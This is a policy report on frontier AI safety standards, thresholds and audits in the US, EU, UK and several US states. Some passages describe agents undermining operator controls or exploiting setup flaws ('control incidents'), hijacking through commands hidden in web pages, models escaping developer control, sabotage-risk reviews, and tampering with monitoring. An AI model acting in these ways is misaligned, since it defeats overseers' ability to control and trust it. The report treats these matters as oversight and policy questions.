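| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Mathematical methods for checking that a neural network copes with altered inputs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation should manage its AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | An overview of how to test AI systems |
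| prEN 18286 | Public enquiry, October 2025 | Quality management for companies subject to the AI Act |

SC 42 was also working on a document about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The document could make safeguard tests more consistent, but someone else would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of these, partly because companies can be certified against it. It is a process standard, under which an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and shows that it identifies, treats and reviews its risks against them. A frontier developer could therefore be certified with a very lax limit on how much its models may help hackers, or with no numerical limit at all. The standards that the European Commission requested cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not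 the danger that a general-purpose model might help someone cause a catastrophe.

### The White House Accord

The largest US agreement on private standards, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, took far less time. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company leaders had drafted its list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

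The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, and to meet to establish standards and best practices. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, and said they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it.

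The Accord set no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced milestones. CNA reported most of them. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a longer passage about the plan for technical controls.

| Commitment in September | Milestone announced in December |
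|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems | A "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by 31 December 2026, and "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
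| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams and auditors | Companies "will aim" for the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance |
| Regular meetings between companies to establish standards and best practices | None reported |

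The controls have to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but the Accord contains none of the five parts of a measurable standard. It doesn't give a quantity to measure or a procedure for measuring it, so no score would count as a failure. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the text creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

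The signatories also include only six of the twelve companies whose frontier frameworks METR compared. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Nvidia did sign, although METR had found no capability thresholds in its framework.

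### Who writes the minimum standards

The "minimum internal standards" due by 31 January 2027 could be the most important part of the agreement, because they are the first part that might contain a number. For example, a company could require its monitoring system to cut off an AI agent within 60 seconds in at least 99 of 100 unannounced drills, which an auditor could check. But a company could also meet the deadline with a document that requires only "appropriate monitoring".

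The White House statement, as CNA and Sputnik report it, doesn't name an author for these standards and includes no promise to publish them. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, there may be six different minimums, and the public may see none of them. The companies could instead agree on a common text at the regular meetings they promised in September, but the reported milestones don't include one.

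The order of the deadlines is awkward too, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards in place. An auditor could use that month to advise on what can be checked, which would probably improve the standards. But a company that writes its standard after choosing its auditor controls both, and can write a standard it already knows it will pass.

The government might later ask for more. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, the day after the companies'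 deadline for their minimum standards.

The pledges that the Biden administration secured from AI companies in July 2023 offer some evidence of how long voluntary commitments last. They covered security testing, information sharing and the detection of AI-generated content. By late 2024, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Google and Salesforce had published progress updates, and a review by MIT Technology Review had found improvements in red teaming and cybersecurity but less in public reporting on what systems could do. It was hard to know how much of this the companies would have done anyway. After Trump won the election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the pledges, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

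### The case for and against private standards

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump defended self-policing by saying that frontier models' complexity makes them hard for outsiders to examine. The National Law Review argues more cautiously that developers have technical knowledge regulators may lack, and that a law prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. Developers also have access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and logs of past incidents, all of which a tester needs to write a good specification.

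The argument from speed also has some merit. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. A developer can revise its framework in weeks, while ISO takes about three years to develop a new standard. Zuckerberg presented the Accord as a start that the companies would build on.

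But a company that can change its own rules in weeks can loosen them as quickly as it tightens them, possibly in the week before a release. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the companies are in a race that leads them to make unsafe decisions, and that the public bears the harm. He sees legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself as the only remedies. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster", according to *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter opinion piece from AI Central.

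The conflict of interest would exist even if everyone at a company were conscientious. A strict threshold can delay a product and cost the company a lot of money, while much of the harm from a lax threshold falls on people outside the company.

Shared standards don't necessarily solve this. If six companies have to agree voluntarily, the one that wants the weakest minimum can insist on it, because it is free to leave. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. The agreed minimum may be closer to the 18% median than to the 54% ceiling.

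Safety standards also draw the opposite objection, that they could limit competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). AI Central applies this to the Accord, arguing that the signatories already operate all four layers and would have no extra costs if Congress turned it into law, but smaller companies and developers of open models would have to pay for new audit teams and committees.

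The published frameworks don't entirely support the claim that the signatories have all this in place. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only six of the twelve had not signed the Accord, so at least one signatory's framework had nothing on the subject, though the company may have had an audit team that the framework didn't mention. The worry that a standard would shield large companies from smaller competitors is reasonable for a process standard, because committees and paperwork cost a small company proportionately more. A performance standard for a named capability would be easier on a small developer whose model is far below the threshold, provided the test was cheap.

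The case for private standards is much stronger for test procedures than for thresholds and decision rules. Developers know better than almost anyone how to bring out a model's abilities, what a run costs and which settings distort the score, so it makes sense for them to draft much of the procedure. But thresholds and decision rules determine how much risk other people should accept, and developers' technical knowledge gives them no special authority to decide that. If Congress ever wrote the Accord's steps into law, it could adopt the companies' procedures and have an agency set the thresholds.

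## Standards written by governments

Congress has not assigned any agency to set thresholds for frontier models. Several public bodies in the United States and Europe write rules about testing, but none has published a score that a model must stay under. These bodies differ mainly in what they can compel a developer to do.

| Public body | What it may set | What it has set | Public score for a dangerous capability? | What follows from crossing a threshold |
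|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Voluntary standards and tests | Guidance, a chemistry benchmark, practices for incidents | No | Nothing |
| Director of the National Security Agency (United States) | The threshold of a secret test of hacking ability | A classified process | No | An invitation to give the government early access |
| European Commission | A compute threshold, and orders to individual developers | 10²⁵ operations, and approval of a code under which developers set their own thresholds | No | Safeguards or no release, with fines for breaches |
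| UK AISI (United Kingdom) | Nothing binding | Tests and methods | No | Nothing automatic |
| California and New York | Binding law | A definition of catastrophe, and a duty to follow one's own framework | No | Whatever the developer's framework promises, with fines for breaking it |

The numbers in public law mostly determine which companies a rule covers or how large a disaster has to be to count under the rule.

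### The American testing centre

CAISSI, until recently called CAISI, can test publicly available models, but it needs the developer's agreement to test one before release. Under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it received access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law requires anyone in the federal government or at an AI company to act on the centre's findings.

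The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A run of UK AISI's simulated corporate network costs about $85. At that price, the centre's budget would pay for more than 100,000 runs, so computing time is unlikely to be the main constraint. Specialists are scarcer, and the centre needs them because even a hard test can quickly become too easy for models, as Zero Energy showed.

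CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*), and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of individual models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The assessments had not resumed by November, though NIST still publishes general guidance on testing.

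Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. Outsiders would find it hard to detect interference without published assessments.

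The US government sometimes stops models despite the centre's weak legal position. By July 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government blocked the models without a published threshold or decision rule, so another developer could not have worked out what score would keep its own model on the market.

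### A chemistry benchmark and a public testbed

DualChem is the first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), older tests mostly used openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions secret.

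Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50% accurate; the best reached about 67%. The models often differed from experts on how serious a question's dual-use risk was. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected.

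Scale announced no pass mark, and it isn't obvious what one would look like, because a score of 67% that would please an ordinary chemist might worry a security official. A standard based on DualChem would probably need to measure both capability, by the model's accuracy with safeguards off, and the safeguards, by how often the released model answers the questions that experts consider high-risk and low-benefit. A government could then cap that rate at, say, 5% for any model whose accuracy exceeds a set level.

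Sehwag said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Questions alone can't measure that, because a novice may be unable to carry out a correct answer or may find the same answer with a web search. An uplift study would still have to establish whether high scores on DualChem lead to greater success in the laboratory.

A different part of NIST launched a testbed for AI models in general, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July (NIST, 2026). Its test data is sequestered, meaning it stays on NIST's systems. Organisations can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing on them. NIST publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty.

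This arrangement would suit a dangerous-capability test quite well, because NIST is a neutral host and the developer never holds the data. But NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first three tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The testbed started with results from one model. NIST intends to expand it to hundreds of tests and to handle controlled but unclassified government data. NIST has set no thresholds, and there is no penalty for ranking last on the leaderboard.

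### Ten practices for AI agents that break the rules

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The practices deal with readiness more than capability, and apply to what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that undermine its operator's rules or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

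The National Law Review describes the practices for each stage. Before a run, the organisation assesses the risk, restricts the agent's network access and builds a way to shut it down quickly, assuming that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the set-up. During the run, it monitors the agent and places canaries, hidden alarms that go off if the agent gets outside its boundaries. After an incident, it preserves the evidence, pauses similar agents, rebuilds the affected systems and tells anyone whose systems the agent compromised.

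None of these practices sets a result the organisation has to achieve. A company that can cut off an agent in 30 seconds and one that takes six hours could both say they have a way to shut it down rapidly. A run can begin or resume once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk, but the practices set no threshold for acceptable risk.

One recommendation comes close to a performance test. Before restarting, the organisation should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The controls pass if they stop the replay, and an outsider with the logs could confirm the result. However, this tests only the route the agent has already used, and a capable agent might find another.

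The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions prompted by an attacker, such as one who hides commands in a web page that the agent reads, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. A hijacked agent could do the same damage as one that acts on its own, but its actions would not be counted. A regulator that capped the number of control incidents per year would therefore need a separate limit for hijacked agents.

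ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on older guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience testing models. NIST also plans to revise that older guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at the workshop for this revision warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If they are right, the time needed to stop an agent would be an obvious thing to measure.

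Developers face no direct penalty for ignoring the practices. But the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. The voluntary document could therefore acquire some legal force, although a court would still have to decide what counts as quick enough.

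### The classified cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closest to creating a federal threshold for a dangerous capability. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the order assigns to the director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, in consultation with other officials.

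The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline.

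Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 March. It could give the government access from 30 January, or decline to take part. If the tests showed that the model could take over well-defended networks, the order would give nobody the power to stop the release. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, since even Zero Energy took a model only hours, but it is much less likely to be enough to design a new test when a model does something unexpected. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the scheme include too short a review, criteria that cover too few models, and developers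 that refuse to join.

#### One body sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation worries that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order is slightly ambiguous, because its sentence about the director refers to determining the threshold and doesn't separately mention individual models. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also reads it as giving the director the final decision on each model.

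The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order contains none.

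The proposal would probably help catch technical errors. An outside team might notice, for example, that the harness had deleted a model's notes and made the model look weaker than it was. The proposal would do less about political pressure because the centres, though they would be independent of the developers, work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

NHTSA also combines the two roles for cars, but its thresholds are public and a manufacturer can examine the evidence against it. A developer that disagreed with the NSA might not be allowed to see the test, so secrecy is a bigger problem than the combination of roles.

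#### How much has to be secret

There is a good security reason for classifying the benchmark. Hickok, who is critical of the order, acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Publishing a test might also reveal to attackers flaws in software that people still use.

She objects that the secrecy shuts out nearly everyone with an interest in the result. A participating company will presumably learn its model's score, but its engineers may not if they lack security clearance. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Researchers can't find out how officials chose the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

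Consistency matters because the administration has been in open conflict with one developer, Anthropic. The Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A secret threshold would make it difficult to prove that officials had treated a company unfairly, or to disprove a false accusation that they had.

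Security is a much stronger reason to keep the tasks secret than to keep the rule secret. If the NSA announced that a model is covered once it completes 20% of a set of secret tasks, an attacker would learn almost nothing about which flaws the tasks contain. The agency could also publish how many models it had tested and how many had crossed the threshold. Reporting to Congress is easier still, because its intelligence committees already receive classified information. Developers might aim just below a published percentage, but that would be hard without seeing the tasks.

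### The European Union

Unlike the American scheme, the European Union's rules are binding. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify which protocols to use or what result is good enough.

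The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance in some other way. The safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

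For each of these risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or improvements after the test. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible, with enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could do.

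The Code covers more parts of a measurable standard than any American federal document, but the developer chooses the numbers. One developer might set its tiers at 20% and 60% of tasks completed on the invented standard's intrusion test, with strong safeguards at the first tier and no release at the second. Another might choose 40% and 80%. A model that completes 35% of the tasks would then need strong safeguards at the first company but not at the second. The Code allows the tiers to differ, though each company must justify its own.

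The Commission's AI Office judges whether those justifications are adequate. A signatory gives the Office its full framework and a report on each model, but the public may see only summaries, which may leave out the thresholds. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

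The Office could use these powers to bring the companies' thresholds closer together. If it rejected a tier of 60% as too high and other developers heard about it, they would probably lower theirs. But the Office would have to explain why 60% was unacceptable when neither the Act nor the Code says how much risk is acceptable, and a developer could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The early cases will therefore be important, and how much other developers learn from them will depend on how much of its reasoning the Commission publishes.

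### The United Kingdom

UK AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer, which also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. Both bodies depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and neither can make a company change a model or delay its release. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law is in force.

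UK AISI still has influence. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISSI had found. The institute also contributes to the work of British regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

One argument for keeping testers and regulators apart is that a company may share an unreleased model more freely with people who can't use the results to block it. Testers can also admit that they are unsure more easily when they don't have to defend a legal decision. But if sharing is voluntary, the company can stop when the results become inconvenient. A law could require developers to give UK AISI access and leave any decision about a release to another body.

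### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.

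These numbers specify how bad an incident must be, but not how likely. A one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance might both be "foreseeable and material", or only the first might be. The definition also leaves out some harms that developers test for. In the earlier ransomware scenario, a criminal gang directs the AI model. If the gang supervised the model closely, the attack wouldn't meet the condition about human oversight, however much damage it did.

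The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. Three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had no capability thresholds, so the requirement isn't trivial. But the law doesn't set the level of any threshold. A developer that releases a model scoring 25% on an intrusion test without safeguards breaks the law if its framework requires them at 20%, but not if its framework requires them at 60%.

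The developer can even move its threshold from 20% to 60%, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This deals with one problem that Stelling and colleagues identified, because outsiders can now see that a threshold has changed and read the company's reasons, although they can't veto the change.

California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report favoured transparency with independent verification. Legislators can require developers to publish a framework without choosing a numerical standard they lack the evidence to defend.

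New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

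The vetoed California bill and the original New York bill would both have gone further than the laws that replaced them, but neither contained a measurable standard. A court would have had to interpret "unreasonable risk", possibly after the harm had occurred. The final laws are easier to enforce because a court can compare what a company did with its written commitments, but the company decides what those commitments are.

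### Federal proposals

Congress has considered going beyond voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, although that bill is mainly about discrimination. It also mentions a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would outline how developers should assess frontier models, test their security and report on them.

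The bill closest to a licensing system is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of advanced models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or could be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill leaves the choice of what to measure to the programme and doesn't specify what score would be too high.

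The Institute for Security and Technology, an American security think tank, has pointed out that federal proposals rely on metrics that do not yet exist. This makes it hard to set a binding threshold soon. A legislature can order an agency to limit the risk of a biological attack, for example, but the agency would lack the same data that Anterola and colleagues needed to quantify that risk. It would be much better placed to set a threshold for network intrusion, where simulated attacks already give repeatable scores.

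The 1972 court decision that interpreted "objective terms" concerned a US car safety rule requiring airbags or other automatic crash protection. The court accepted that NHTSA could require technology that manufacturers were still developing. But it sent the rule back because the agency hadn't specified the test dummy precisely enough for different testers to get the same result, and NHTSA had to improve the dummy before it could enforce the requirement. A law on frontier models could plan for this by giving an agency a deadline to develop and validate a test for each capability, and making the threshold binding only once the test was ready.

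## Checking that a standard has been met

If an agency made a threshold binding, someone would still have to check that developers ran the test properly and acted on the result. NHTSA buys cars from dealers and has laboratories crash-test them. An unreleased AI model is not for sale, so an outside checker has to get access from the developer.

### The steps of an audit

An audit compares what a company did with stated criteria. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to adding extra safeguards before it releases any model that completes at least 20 of a secret set of 100 intrusion tasks. The developer reports that its new model completed 15, releases it without the safeguards, and hires an auditor to check.

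The auditor checks whether the company has kept the promise in the framework. The auditor also has to decide what the audit covers, and it is easy to make this scope too narrow. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the public product and misses a riskier model that the company uses internally or has customised for one client. The scope also has to include a model's settings, because connecting the model to a new tool or loosening a filter can make it more dangerous.

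The auditor needs access to the model with its safeguards off, the logs of all 100 attempts, and staff who can explain the logs. The company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's own tests, because it could then prepare later models for them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

A log is stronger evidence than a manager's written statement, and repeating the test is stronger still. Checking only part of the record can miss an error that matters. If the developer had wrongly marked five successful attempts as failures, the true score would be 20 and the promise would apply. An auditor who read a random 30 of the 85 logs marked as failures would have about an 11% chance of missing all five. Reading 38 would bring that chance below 5%.

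The auditor then writes an opinion that gives the conclusion, the reasons for it and the auditor's confidence in it. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records any objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Under the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

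### What an auditor can conclude without agreed criteria

If the framework required safeguards only once a model completed 60 tasks, the auditor could check a model that completed 55 just as carefully and correctly report full compliance. The report would show that the company had followed its framework, but not that the model was safe to release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that no universally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier models. It suggests drawing on laws, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. It also says auditors should be free to choose their own metrics and decide what counts as success. That would stop a company from dictating an easy test, but each auditor would then be setting its own standard. One auditor might fail a model that another would pass, and a company that can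 choose between them has a reason to hire the more lenient one.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise. This is partly why agreement on criteria is slow.

An outside reviewer can still do more than check whether a company kept its promises. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, considers whether Anthropic explained its evidence for each major claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. A reviewer may disagree with a claim even if it meets the first two criteria.

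When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it had an unredacted copy, a draft critique by another team at Anthropic, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) also assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. But METR's verdict is an expert judgement, and Anthropic breaks no rule if it releases a model that METR has doubts about.

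Developers sometimes bring in outside assessors for extra expertise or staff, for example to design a test in a specialised field (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). This work can make a model safer, but it isn't meant to check the developer's claims, so the developer shouldn't present it as an audit.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much evidence is behind an auditor's opinion.

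| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the model's interface, with some safeguards switched off; company statements, taken largely on trust | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
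| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeats of some company tests; partial access to the model's internals; computing records; interviews across several teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
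| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks for tampering with hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 its authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought that, if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profit evaluators that would probably carry out such audits, and so have an interest in demand for the audits.

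The levels describe how sure an auditor is, not how strict the standard is. In the paper's example of an AAL-2 finding, the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its own release procedure. At AAL-4, an auditor could be almost certain that a company had kept to a threshold of 60 tasks, even though 60 might be far too high. More assurance is worthwhile mainly when the company has a strong incentive to cheat, because audits at the two lower levels may catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch deception.

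The paper found that most assessments at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Developers' reports sometimes left out the testers' names. Most testers had only an ordinary user's access, and their methods varied widely in quality. Each contract was confidential and negotiated separately. Tests covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders retest them. Testers concentrated on models and rarely examined the company's safeguards or safety culture. Only a few developers took part, and testers depended on those developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) likewise found the wider field of AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

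### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which Illinois otherwise largely copied.

Illinois' frontier AI safety law requires some frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. The duty applies to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor's report must describe how far the developer complied and make recommendations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Other parts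 of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

As in California, developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor could catch a developer that ignored its own threshold but would have little basis for objecting to a lax threshold.

The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed doesn't count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deploying it. This makes auditing easier in one respect, because a developer can hand over an unreleased model without taking on the duties that come with deployment.

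According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended the bill to clarify who qualifies as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They did so partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, which will presumably be audited. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

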